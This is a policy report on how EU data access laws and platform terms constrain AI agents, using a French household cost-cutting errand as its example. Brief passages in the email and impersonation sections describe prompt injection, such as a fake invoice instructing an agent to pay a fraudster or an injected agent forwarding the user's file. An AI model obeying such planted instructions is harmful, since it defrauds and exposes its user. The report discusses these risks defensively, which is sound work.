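# Data portability and interoperability rules as limits on what AI agents can do

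## AI agents, data access laws and the question of friction

Data portability and interoperability rules require companies to let people move their data out of a service, or to let other companies' software connect to it. The European Union has several such laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a data access right, which is the right to get a copy of the data a company holds about them, and in some cases a right to take that data elsewhere. The Data Act covers data from connected products such as cars and thermostats. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on very large platform companies that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Separate payment rules, commonly known as open banking, let customers give other firms access to their bank accounts.

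Legislators drafted data portability and interoperability rules when AI agents barely existed. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps for a user, such as reading files, filling in forms or making payments. It can do this only where it has access to the user's data and accounts, so these rules and platforms' own terms now determine much of what it can do.

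### A household errand

Suppose a woman in France asks an agent to cut her household costs within a month. The agent has to work out where her money goes, find cheaper arrangements and set them up. To do this, it needs access to five places, most of them controlled by different companies.

| Place | What the agent must read | What it must change | EU rules that bear on it most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
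| Bank | Payments, direct debits | Stop a standing order, pay a new supplier | Open banking rules |
| Smart heating | Temperatures, schedules, energy use | Lower the heating in empty rooms | Data Act |
| Shopping account | Past orders, subscriptions | Cancel a subscription, buy a cheaper product | GDPR, DMA |
| Phone | Calendar, notifications | Start actions in other apps | DMA |
| Email | Bills, contracts, renewal notices | Send a cancellation | GDPR |

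Read access is permission to see data, while write access is permission to change something, send something or pay. An agent with only read access can list savings for the woman, but she has to make them herself. The deadline also matters, because a copy of her data that arrives in the fourth week is not much use.

Parts of the errand go beyond what the French market offers. According to *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, French users could ask agents for product recommendations, but agentic commerce, in which the agent also makes the purchase, was not yet available. That finding may already be out of date. Loupia (2026), in *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur*, reported that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, opened its payment step on 28 September to assistants working in the user's browser.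 The woman still cannot use ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for agents that OpenAI presented in November. It is launching first for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who must approve every transaction, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI lance ChatGPT Wallet pour les paiements par agents IA* (2026).

### What an agent needs

To run the errand, the agent needs data to read, a channel to act through and authority to act.

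*AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability* (Bostoen and Krämer, 2024) lists the inputs for an agent on a mobile device: AI models, chips, cloud computing, integration with the phone's operating system, and integration with other companies' apps and services. A developer can license a model and rent computing power, but access to the operating system and to other companies' services is harder to buy, because the owner may be a competitor or may not want agents there. To book travel automatically, for example, an agent may need the phone's location, calendar, maps and browser. Some developers are also better placed than others to get this access. The Autorité de la concurrence puts the combined market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 84%. Of these, only Google also makes Android, so its agent has access to that operating system from the start, while the others have to request it.

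Email is a special case because so much else passes through it. The Data Protection Commission, the Irish privacy regulator that leads GDPR supervision of several global technology companies, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that connecting an agent to private messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale". The people who write to the woman probably do not know that an agent reads their messages. The regulator's immediate concern was that companies would use such messages to train AI models, and it obtained commitments from several of them not to do so. Even if the messages are never used for training, they are still exposed to the agent. Anyone can also send text to a mailbox, which makes it an obvious place for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an agent reads turn the agent against its user. For example, a fake invoice could contain an instruction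 to pay a fraudster, and the damage would depend on whether the agent also had write access to the bank account.

A customer has to give an agent permission, and the company has to accept that the agent acts for her. Her permission alone can leave her responsible for the agent's mistakes. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) for its US store, customers accept responsibility for all activity under their account or password. If her agent orders forty filters instead of four, the order is hers under that contract.

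The channel through which an agent reaches a user's data determines how much of the user's permission it can use. With a downloaded copy, the agent can search the file and add up the spending in it, but changing the file doesn't change the account. An API (application programming interface) lets one program request data or actions from another on terms set by the API's owner. The owner can offer read access without write access, cap the number of requests, or cut a client off. In screen automation, the agent operates an app or website as a person would, by reading the screen and clicking or typing. This needs no special interface from the platform, and in principle it lets the agent do anything the user can. That creates a safety risk, because the same login that lets an agent look through the user's orders usually lets it place one.

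### Portability, interoperability and delegation

People often use "access" for several distinct legal ideas. Data portability is the right or ability to move data from one service to another in a usable format. Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange data or commands while both keep running, as when a heating system accepts instructions from another company's agent. Delegation means letting an agent use the powers a user already has in an account, without moving the data elsewhere.

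Delegation is the least settled of these in law. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a narrow right to delegate and analyse it with an economic model. The user must be able to revoke the agent's authority. The agent acts as her representative, not as a new account holder, and can do only what she could do herself. The right covers only how she uses the account, so it creates no claim to extract data, bypass security or demand a new API. They argue that existing digital rights do not directly address delegation, so a platform can comply with portability rules while prohibiting automated use of accounts.

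Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to give users, and third parties authorised by users, free "effective portability" of the data that users provide or generate, with continuous and real-time access. Amazon's *DMA Compliance Report* (2026), for example, describes two ways to get this data out of its European stores.

One way is an API that Amazon built for portability. The company behind the agent opens a developer account, submits details of its business identity, and goes through checks on its business, privacy and security. It can then put a button in its app. When the woman clicks the button, she logs in to Amazon with two-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof of identity) and chooses which categories of data to share, how far back they should go, and how long the permission should last, from a single transfer up to a year. During that period, the agent's software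 can request her data at any time, for instance every day. The other way is a download page called Transfer Your Data. She files a request, confirms it through a security email, and later receives a notice that the files are ready. Both ways provide the same data in JSON, a format that programs read easily.

An agent could learn from this data what she buys, how often and at what price. It could not cancel a subscription or order a cheaper detergent, because both tools only export data. To do those things, it would have to act inside her account, where Amazon's contract applies.

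The Amazon conditions have a section on agents, which they define as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or entity. This definition is broad enough to include a simple script. An agent must identify itself in every web request, must not imitate human typing or solve the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, and must stay away if Amazon has asked it to. Amazon may limit any agent's access "at our sole discretion". This lets Amazon ban agents but does not itself ban them, though an agent that identifies itself as required is easy to block. According to Loupia, Amazon forbids purchases by unauthorised agents on its site. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* reports that a later revision of the conditions kept the section on agents. These are the US terms, so they are evidence of the company's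 policy but do not establish what a customer in France has agreed to.

Article 6(9) and the conditions do not conflict on their face. The article concerns data, and the conditions concern who may operate the account.

### Laws with other aims

Legislators did not write these rules to decide what AI agents should do. The GDPR is a privacy law, and its access and portability rights are meant to give people control over data about them. The DMA is a competition measure. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) starts from the concern that a small group of gatekeepers controls large digital ecosystems, and that this harms fair treatment and "contestability", the chance for newcomers to challenge an established firm. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, note that arguments for portability usually appeal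 to innovation and competition. They think the existing rights are too weak, and they imagine personal agents that use a consumer's entire data history.

Bostoen and Krämer reviewed the EU's digital legislation in 2024 and found that none of the acts mentioned AI agents. The closest match was the DMA's category of "virtual assistants", and the drafting history suggests that lawmakers had voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa in mind. In July 2026 the Commission deliberately applied one of these laws to AI, though still to help competitors. It required Google to open Android features to rival AI services. Bologa (2026) counts 11 such features in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*.

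The rules limit agents mostly as a side effect. So neither the lack of a right for agents nor a right that happens to help them is evidence of how safe lawmakers thought agents were.

### Where the limits come from

Barriers that look alike to the woman can have quite different origins, and the remedy depends on the origin.

Some frictions exist because a legal right is too narrow for an agent. Article 6(9) of the Digital Markets Act entitles a user to her order history but not to have software place orders for her. As Bostoen and Krämer read it, the Data Act covers connected products but not digital services without a physical device, so it can help with a connected heating system but not with a shopping account. Only a legislature can fully close such a gap, although regulators and courts can sometimes interpret a right broadly.

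Others exist because a company has refused to let agents in. Amazon is one example. Another is eBay, which has changed its terms to forbid "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" (bots that run on large language models) without its permission, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI 'Buy-For-Me' Agents*. Shopify faced a similar decision and opened its checkout, but left the final approval to the user. No law required the two companies to choose differently. A company may still have good reasons to refuse, such as preventing fraud, and Zhang and Xu point out that the same technical restriction can both protect users and shut out rivals.

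A third group of barriers comes from legal duties that require a check before data are shared. In the speech *The Digital Markets Act*, Amazon's director of EU public policy described the difficulty from the company's side (Waterworth, 2026). The DMA requires Amazon to share a customer's data with any third party the customer authorises, while the GDPR requires it to protect those data, so Amazon risks breaching the DMA if it checks applicants strictly and the GDPR if it does not. Waterworth added that 75% of requests come from entities outside the EU, many of which appear to be data brokers. This figure needs some caution because it comes from a company that wants the DMA changed, and it was given without the number of requests or the share that turned out to be harmful. Being based outside Europe is also a poor sign of bad faith in this market, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all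 American. The underlying problem is still real, because someone has to make sure that the company asking for the woman's purchase history is the one she meant. The sensible aim is to make the check faster and more reliable, since abolishing it would also remove the protection.

In practice the categories overlap. Amazon ends every API permission after a year at most, citing both security and the GDPR. Whether this limit is a legal duty or Amazon's preference depends on how one reads the GDPR, and Amazon has a stake in that reading. Bologa argues that regulators should test such security objections and be truly open to upholding them. That seems right, and it means assessing each barrier separately.

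### The two questions

From here on, "friction" means delay, cost, identity checks, missing interfaces or refusals that make an agent's action slower or impossible. Anyone deciding whether to lower, keep or replace a particular piece of friction needs answers to two questions.

Whether current rules limit an agent like the woman's depends on how they work in practice. A legal barrier may hardly matter if the agent can get the same result through another channel. Even a broad right to data may help little if the data arrive late or in a form the agent cannot act on.

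Friction could plausibly reduce both kinds of danger here, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an agent, or access opened for agents, for fraud, theft or spying. Loss of control means an AI system acts outside what its users and developers intended, in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. Some theories of AI risk depend on slow and patchy access giving people time to notice that something has gone wrong.

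Friction is not always placed where the risk is. Amazon vets companies that want a customer's data through its API, but the customer can download the same data and give the file to anyone, including a company that would have failed the vetting. ChatGPT Wallet places friction much closer to the risk by stopping the agent for approval before each payment.

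## Obtaining personal data through an agent under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to almost every company the woman deals with, so her agent can use it where the EU's more specialised laws do not help. Her mobile operator, her home insurer and the supermarket that runs her loyalty scheme must all respond if she asks for her data. Together they have records of her mobile tariff and usage, when her insurance policy renews and what she spends on food.

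Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to access their personal data, and Article 20 gives them a right to data portability. Article 12 sets the procedure for both, including the deadline and the grounds for refusal.

### Who is asking

A request needs no special form, so an email is enough, and an AI model can write one in seconds. The person making the request does not have to give a reason. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of their medical records, even though they wanted the records for a claim against a dentist.

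Who makes a request for personal data depends on whose name it is sent in. If the agent drafts the email and sends it from the user's own address, the user is making the request and the agent is a writing tool. If the company that runs the agent files the request in its own name, the company is acting as the user's representative, and the recipient has to be satisfied that the user appointed it. The software cannot be the representative because it has no legal personality.

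The GDPR does not regulate how someone appoints a representative to request their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepts requests through representatives in its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), but leaves proof of their authority to national law. In France, a 2019 decree requires the representative to prove its own identity, the identity of the person it represents, and the mandate, including its duration and exact purpose. The mandate must also state whether the representative may receive the answer. A box ticked at sign-up, allowing an assistant to "manage my accounts", would probably not be specific enough.

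When the EDPB wrote its guidelines, it had in mind online portals that send requests for the people who log in to them. If a company finds a portal's security inadequate, it does not have to deliver the data there and can use its own secure procedure instead. By the same reasoning, the insurer could accept a request from the agent's developer but send the file to the woman, who would then have to pass it on herself.

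California's consumer privacy act regulations specify more of this in advance. They let people use an "authorized agent", a person or business they have authorised to act for them. The company that receives the request may require the consumer's signed permission, and may also ask her to verify her identity or confirm the permission directly. The agent may use her data only to fulfil or verify the request and to prevent fraud. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, built its Permission Slip app on this rule, and an AI developer could do something similar.

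Under the Californian rule, a developer knows what proof to prepare, whereas a developer serving customers across the EU has to allow for 27 national laws on representation. The Californian rule is no faster than the GDPR, since companies have 45 days to answer and can extend that to 90.

### Identity checks, deadlines and refusals

A company with reasonable doubts about a requester's identity may ask for more information to confirm it. The EDPB wants these checks to be proportionate. If the woman already has an online account, logging in is usually enough. The board discourages companies from routinely asking for copies of identity cards, which create a risk of their own.

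The company must answer without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it tells the data subject about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The EDPB accepts that the company can pause this period while it waits for proof of identity, as long as it asked for the proof promptly.

These periods suit someone who wants to check whether a company is using her data lawfully, but a company can comply with the law and still take the whole month available for the errand.

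A company can refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee, if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It may also withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights. This could apply to recorded calls or correspondence that mention someone else, but it rarely justifies withholding the entire file.

### What the file contains

The two rights overlap, but an agent that relies on only one of them will miss something.

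| | Article 15: access | Article 20: portability |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | All personal data the company holds about her, including its own inferences | Data she provided, including records of her use of the service |
| Where it applies | Any legal basis for using the data | Automated processing based on consent or a contract |
| Format | A commonly used electronic form, if she asked electronically | Structured, commonly used and machine-readable |
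| Direct transfer to another company | No such right | Where technically feasible |
| Later updates | New request | New request |
| Power to act in the account | None | None |

A supermarket's list of a customer's purchases falls under both Article 15, on access, and Article 20, on portability. If the supermarket has also labelled her a price-sensitive shopper, only Article 15 covers the label, because Article 20 is limited to data the user has "provided". Under the regulators' 2017 guidelines on portability, this includes data that a company observes, such as a search history, but not the conclusions it draws from them. Those conclusions could be useful to an agent trying to cut costs, since an insurer's risk category may explain a high premium better than the payment history does.

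Article 20 used to be attractive mainly for its format, because conventional software could import a structured file but could do little with a PDF. Today's agents can read both, so Article 15's broader coverage is now relatively more valuable to them. Structured files are still safer for arithmetic over thousands of rows, so a careful agent would invoke both articles in one letter.

According to the regulation's preamble, companies have no duty to adopt or maintain compatible systems, so an agent cannot count on direct transfer. If the mobile operator has built no connection to the agent's developer, it can say that a direct transfer is not feasible. The woman then downloads the file and uploads it to the agent.

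Neither right provides continuous access. Each provides a copy that is not updated after the company makes it, whereas Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to offer continuous access. The agent could approximate this by requesting a new copy every week, but the GDPR's preamble refers to access at "reasonable intervals", and the regulation lists repetition as an example of what can make a request excessive.

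The GDPR lets the woman have wrong data corrected, have some data erased and stop direct marketing, and her agent could write all of those requests. They affect what a company stores about her and how it uses that data, but they don't cancel a phone contract or lower an insurance premium. Fenwick and colleagues describe people's control over their data as "partial (and often illusory)", because they end up negotiating it with the companies that hold the data. For the agent's purposes, that is a fair description of the right to a copy, but the GDPR gives the agent no power to negotiate over when it comes to actions such as cancelling a contract.

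### How companies answer

Researchers have tested these rights by using them, and the results are uneven.

In *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, vendors fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and 19% to 26% of vendors could not be reached or never replied. Some sent misleading answers. The success rate fell between the GDPR's start in May 2018 and the end of the study. The researchers blamed many of the problems on vendors handling emailed requests manually.

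For *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*, Wong and Henderson (2019) made 230 portability requests. They received files in many formats, some of which did not meet the GDPR's requirements, and some companies confused portability with other rights. *Data Portability Between Online Services* (Syrmoudis et al., 2021) examined 182 online services, including the hundred most visited websites in Germany. Popular services exported more data than smaller ones, offered more ways to import it, and checked identities more thoroughly, although the researchers had expected the leading services to export as little as possible. They attribute this to the lack of working infrastructure for moving data directly to a competitor, which left incumbents with little to fear from generous exports.

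Regulators' findings are more positive than those of the field studies. In 2024, 32 data protection authorities questioned 1,185 organisations about how they handle access requests, and two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance between average and high. However, the organisations were describing their own procedures, and someone who sends a real request may have a different experience. The field studies are several years old, and large companies have since improved their download tools. It would still be unwise to give an agent a task that depends on every company answering on time.

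### What an agent can do with the files

*LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such exports are useful once an agent has them. The paper argues that only the user can combine data from rival platforms. Amazon has a record of her purchases and Google has a record of her searches, but neither will share its records with the other.

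Fifteen participants downloaded their own data from services including Amazon, Google and X. They kept the files on their computers and removed or obscured sensitive details before an agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, processed the files. They reported only summary results to the researchers.

In one task, the agent used a year of a participant's history to predict Amazon purchases by ranking a list of products. The list mixed what the person bought in the following three months with 40 decoys from related categories. With Amazon data alone, at least one real purchase appeared in the top five in 86.6% of 351 tests. Adding Google searches and YouTube history raised this to 90.0%, and raised the share of all real purchases that reached the top five from 60.1% to 63.9%. The researchers withheld Google data from the final week before each prediction so that it would not reveal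 the answer.

In the other task, the agent recommended YouTube videos, and participants judged them without knowing which data the agent had used to choose each one. They wanted to watch 53.3% of the videos chosen from YouTube data alone and 61.6% of those chosen from the combined data. Most of the gain came from videos outside their usual viewing, where the share they wanted to watch rose from 45.3% to 58.3%.

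The gains are modest, and the 351 purchase tests came from only 15 people, so they provide less independent information than tests of 351 different people would. The combined condition also gave the agent more data overall. Wang and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that future studies need to separate the benefit of using several platforms from the benefit of having more data.

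The study's task also differs from the household errand. It measured whether an agent could predict what people would buy or watch, and an agent that is good at this could just as easily help the woman spend more. But the study also found that an ordinary agent can make sense of raw exports from several companies without special training, so her agent could match a subscription charge to an account she never opens, even though the two facts are in different files.

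The paper considers two objections that apply to her: most people will not bother to download and organise large files for an uncertain benefit, and sending everything to one AI provider could give it a more complete profile than any platform had. It answers that better tools will reduce the effort and that models will increasingly run on people's own devices. That may well happen, but it does not protect a woman who uploads her files to a cloud service this month.

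### Impersonation

Someone who poses as another person can use the right to obtain a copy of one's data to get that person's information. In *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur asked more than 150 organisations for data about his fiancée and co-author, Casey Knerr, who had agreed to the experiment. He began with little more than her name and some contact details, and used information from early replies to make later requests more convincing. Of the 83 organisations known to hold data about her, about 24% released personal information without verifying who was asking. Another 16% wanted a form of identification that would have been easy to forge, which he did not supply, and 39% asked for strong proof. The material he obtained included her US Social Security number and passwords from old breaches.

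Di Martino and colleagues reached a similar result in *Personal Information Leakage by Abusing the GDPR 'Right of Access'* (2019). Using forged documents and information that anyone could find online, they tried to impersonate consenting people at 55 organisations and succeeded at 15. The replies contained financial transactions, website visits and location histories.

*Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR 'Right of Access' Policies* (2022) is a follow-up by Di Martino's group, which went back to 40 organisations after giving them two years to improve. Of the organisations that had been vulnerable, 53% had not fixed the problem, and 27% of those that had passed had potentially weakened their checks.

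None of these experiments needed an AI agent, but an agent would greatly reduce the work of writing 150 letters, keeping up the correspondence and reusing the information in the replies. Image generators also make documents easier to forge. Restricting legitimate agents would do little about the weakness in recipients' checks, because a thief can send a letter written by software without disclosing it.

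A company can improve its checks without making them slow by requiring a login or by sending a confirmation to the email address it already has on file, much as California allows companies to confirm an agent's permission with the consumer. Either measure would stop an outsider who writes from a newly created address, but not someone who had taken over the woman's mailbox or a prompt injection that made her own agent request a file and forward it. An agent that can read her email can confirm its own requests, so the confirmation should go to a device or app that the agent does not control.

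### Requests in bulk and the Digital Omnibus

Because agents make requests so easy to send, companies could receive more than they can handle. An agent can write to every company in the woman's inbox in an afternoon, and a million agents can do the same for a million people. A small company with one person handling privacy matters still has to read each request.

There is little evidence that people are already using AI agents to request their data on a large scale. Law firms that advise employers describe receiving long AI-written requests, but no regulator appears to publish a separate count of them. Automated request letters are also older than AI agents. The German non-profit Datenanfragen.de has for years offered a free generator that fills in the company's address and the legal wording.

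Under current law, making many requests is not in itself abuse. In 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a man who had filed 77 complaints with the Austrian data protection authority in about 20 months. It held that the authority could not call the complaints excessive because of their number alone, and had to show an abusive intention. The case concerned complaints to a regulator, but the rule for requests to companies has the same wording.

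In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the test as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the proposal would have let companies refuse or charge for access requests when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Companies would also have had to prove only to a "reasonable level" that a request was excessive, and the proposal's explanatory text treated overly broad requests as excessive.

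That wording could have applied to the household's agent. The woman wants her data to save money, which is not data protection, and an agent that does not know what a company holds will naturally ask for all of it. Refusal would still have required an "abuse", and the Commission's examples concerned bad faith, such as provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation. But a company that disliked agents would have had a new argument for refusing their requests. The wording could also have affected other people with practical motives. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concluded that the proposal weakens workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

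The EU's privacy regulators welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it tied to abusive intention, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The member states moved in that direction in the Council of the EU's *Third Compromise text* (May 2026), under which a request is excessive if the company can demonstrate such an intention. Repeated requests may point to abuse but "are not automatically excessive in nature". An intention test is better for agents because it depends on what the person is trying to do, whatever tool drafted the request. It does little for a small company facing thousands of sincere requests. A self-service download page is a better remedy for that than a broader right to refuse.

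The proposal is still far from law. The Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026) records five compromise texts in six months and a call from EU leaders to finish all such packages by the end of 2026. The member states announced their agreed position only on 21 October, and its final wording on access requests may differ from the May draft. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the Parliament was expected to settle its position in February 2027. Its negotiations with the Council can start only after that (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

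Even February now looks doubtful. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, which supports the package, reported in December that the Parliament had paused its talks because of a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. Members also have many amendments to settle. The privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 on privacy alone for its *Ranking* of their positions. Until the two institutions agree, the existing Article 12 applies and the woman does not have to explain her motive.

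### The household after 30 days

If the agent sent its requests on the first day from the woman's own email address, the results would probably be mixed, given how companies have behaved in the studies.

The files from Amazon and Google arrive early because both companies have download tools, though she has to log in and approve each export. Her mobile operator answers in the fourth week with a PDF showing that she pays for far more data than she uses. The insurer asks for proof of identity, waits for her reply and has not yet sent anything. The supermarket says it needs another two months. A streaming service does not respond. She can complain to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, but not in time to affect this month's bills.

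So the agent holds several copies of past records, each accurate up to a different date. It can use them to recommend a cheaper mobile plan and list the subscriptions she seems not to use. It cannot see whether her usage has changed since the operator produced the file, and the operator keeps charging her for the old plan until she cancels it or lets the agent into her account to do so.

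## Obtaining data from connected products under the EU Data Act

An agent can compare phone tariffs using a month-old record of phone use, but it can stop the woman from heating an empty bedroom only if it knows what is happening there now.

The Data Act is better suited than the GDPR to obtaining data from connected products. The law (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023) has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives people a right to the data their connected products generate, as a live feed where feasible, and a right to have that data sent to another company.

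### Who holds what

The user is whoever owns the product, rents or leases it, or receives a digital service for it. The woman qualifies whether she bought her thermostats or they came with a rented flat, though in a rented flat the landlord may also be a user. The data holder is the company that has the data, typically the manufacturer, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's fact sheet *Data access and data use*. The third party is the company she chooses to receive the data, in this case the agent's provider.

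A provider can have two of these roles. The act also covers "related services", such as an app that sends commands to a product, and virtual assistants when they interact with a product. If the agent adjusts the heating, its provider may therefore become a data holder too, and the woman could ask the provider for a record of the commands, for example to find out why the living room was cold.

A thermostat in a shared bedroom also shows when the user's partner is there, and the act creates no legal basis for sharing someone else's personal data. The manufacturer may anonymise the data or send only what relates to the user, but neither is easy when one thermostat covers both people. The provider would probably need the partner's consent or another legal basis under the GDPR.

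### From the thermostat to the agent

The woman, or someone acting for her, asks the manufacturer to share the data with the agent's provider. A simple electronic request is enough, and the manufacturer may ask only for the information it needs to confirm that she is a user. The act sets no deadline in days but requires the manufacturer to respond without undue delay. That should mean a fast response if the manufacturer already has an API, but without one, how long it may take could be disputed.

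The provider needs a contract with the woman that sets out what it may do with the data, such as looking for ways to cut her heating bill. It also needs a contract with the manufacturer, whose terms must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The manufacturer cannot charge her, but it can charge the provider reasonable compensation, limited to the cost of sharing if the provider is a small or medium-sized company. Negotiating with the manufacturer could easily take longer than everything else. A large provider has the resources to reach terms with dozens of heating brands, while a start-up may manage only three.

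The manufacturer then has to deliver the data in a machine-readable format, at the same quality as its own copy, with timestamps and any other information needed to interpret them. Where relevant and technically feasible, it must do so "continuously and in real-time". If the thermostats report to its servers every five minutes, the manufacturer would struggle to justify sending a weekly file. The agent probably cannot demand more frequent data from thermostats that report once a day, because the right covers only data that the manufacturer has or can get without disproportionate effort.

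The provider may use the data only for the purposes it agreed with the woman, and it must delete personal data once those purposes no longer require it. It may not profile her beyond what the service requires, or pass the data to another company without a contract with her. It may train models on her bedroom temperatures only if it has agreed that with her.

Newer products may make the request unnecessary. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Data Act September 2026 Deadline* (2026) explains that manufacturers must design products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can access the data directly, where relevant and technically feasible. This duty does not cover thermostats she had already installed by then.

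### What manufacturers can leave out or refuse

The act covers raw data and data that a company has processed just enough to make them understandable, such as a temperature in degrees. This includes her own settings and readings from periods when the heating was on standby. The act does not cover information that the manufacturer infers with complex proprietary software. If the system has estimated how quickly the flat loses heat, the manufacturer can withhold that estimate, although a capable agent could make its own from the temperatures. Article 15 of the GDPR partly fills this gap by letting her request inferences about herself, such as when she is usually home.

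Some useful data are missing for other reasons. The act does not treat the power supply as a related service, so the agent may learn when the heating ran but has to find the price of electricity in her bills. Manufacturers' design choices largely determine which data a product can make available. The act mostly exempts products made by small companies.

Manufacturers can also protect trade secrets. They must first try to agree confidentiality measures with the recipient, and can withhold the secret data if the two sides don't reach an agreement or the recipient breaks it. They can refuse outright only in exceptional cases. According to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026), the current rule requires the manufacturer to show, case by case, that serious economic damage is highly likely despite all possible precautions, and to notify the national authority. Detailed diagnostic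 data from a boiler might meet that test, but room temperatures rarely would.

The safety ground for restricting access is also narrow. A manufacturer and a user can agree to restrict access if sharing the data could undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously harm people's health, safety or security. A manufacturer could plausibly invoke this ground for data that would help an intruder take control of a boiler, but not merely because it finds AI agents inconvenient.

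Finally, neither the woman nor the provider may use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one the data came from, such as a rival thermostat. The ban does not extend to services, so the provider can use her readings to offer a better energy-saving service than the manufacturer's. This restriction is minor for most agent providers, but it would matter to one that also makes household devices.

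### Google's agent and a smaller rival's

The act excludes gatekeepers from receiving data at a user's request. Lawmakers thought these companies were already so good at acquiring data that they did not need the right, and that including them would reduce its benefits for smaller firms. The exclusion applies to the whole company, so it covers Google's Gemini as well as the services that made Google a gatekeeper. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft are also excluded as whole companies.

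Google is not allowed to encourage or pay the woman to send it her thermostat data. It cannot even accept a file she obtained with her own Data Act request. Mistral, a French AI developer that is not a gatekeeper, is allowed to do all three.

| How the heating data might reach the agent | Google | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer sends them at her request | No | Yes |
| She requests them under the Data Act and uploads them | No | Yes |
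| She requests them under the GDPR and uploads them | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer agrees voluntarily to share them | Yes | Yes |

The routes in the last two rows make the exclusion much weaker than it looks. Room temperatures in her home are usually personal data, so she can often get the same readings under the GDPR and give them to anyone, though not as a live feed. Google would also probably be unable to tell which right she had used to obtain a file. Voluntary agreements allow a live feed, and many manufacturers already want their products to work with Google's smart-home software. Google's size makes it easier to get data through these agreements, while a smaller company may need to rely on the law.

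The exclusion can also affect Google's smaller competitors. A provider that receives the woman's data may not pass them on to a gatekeeper or subcontract its service to one, but it may use a gatekeeper's cloud computing. A start-up's agent might, for example, send her temperatures to a Gemini model through Google's cloud. This looks like ordinary use of a cloud service if Google only runs the model on the start-up's instructions, and more like subcontracting if Google provides most of the service. The start-up would want legal advice before assuming that it is only using a cloud service.

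The exclusion is poorly targeted as a safety measure because it depends on a company's size rather than on how well the company protects data. A careless provider with ten employees is still eligible to receive a record of when the woman's home is empty.

### Reading the thermostat without turning it down

The Data Act gives the user of a connected product read access but not write access. Her agent may receive a live feed showing that the bedroom is at 21 degrees and has been empty since morning, but the act does not require the manufacturer to accept an instruction to lower the temperature. The act's preamble mentions services that send commands to products, but only to bring data from those services within the act's scope.

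The agent can change the temperature directly only if the manufacturer provides a way to do so. Some manufacturers offer an API for commands, and some support Matter, an industry standard that lets one company's software control another's devices. Otherwise, the agent can operate the heating app with the woman's login, if the terms allow it, or tell her what to change.

This limit may matter less to her than it first appears, because much of the saving could come from one change to the weekly schedule, which she can make herself in a minute. It matters more if the heating has to respond all day to electricity prices or to people coming and going, because a live feed is then of little use without control of the heating.

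### Cloud switching and automated contracts

Two other parts of the Data Act affect agents indirectly. The first covers switching between "data processing services", mainly cloud computing. An agent provider that rents servers from Google, Amazon or Microsoft depends on a company with a competing agent. The act requires cloud companies to let customers leave with their data, normally after no more than two months' notice and a 30-day transition, and bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. These rules make it easier to build an independent agent, but don't give it any more access to the woman's data.

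Article 36 covers smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. A manufacturer and an agent provider might use one to release each day's heating data when a payment arrives. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, the article applies to vendors of applications that use smart contracts and to businesses that deploy such contracts for others to carry out data-sharing agreements. They must control access, archive the transaction data and code, keep the program consistent with the agreement, and provide a mechanism for "safe termination or interruption".

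If a thief took over the provider's account, someone could therefore halt the automatic deliveries. But Article 36 does not apply to an ordinary API, and an AI agent is not a smart contract merely because it acts automatically. Halting deliveries also would not prevent an agent from using data it had already received. General controls for stopping agents would have to come from elsewhere.

### Changes under the Digital Omnibus

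The Digital Omnibus would delete Article 36. The Council of the EU's draft mandate of June 2026 kept the deletion, on the grounds that there are no harmonised standards for concepts such as "robustness" and that an interruption mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains, whose records nobody can alter. That is a reasonable argument for exempting such blockchains, but a weaker one for dropping the requirement where a company could easily build in such a mechanism.

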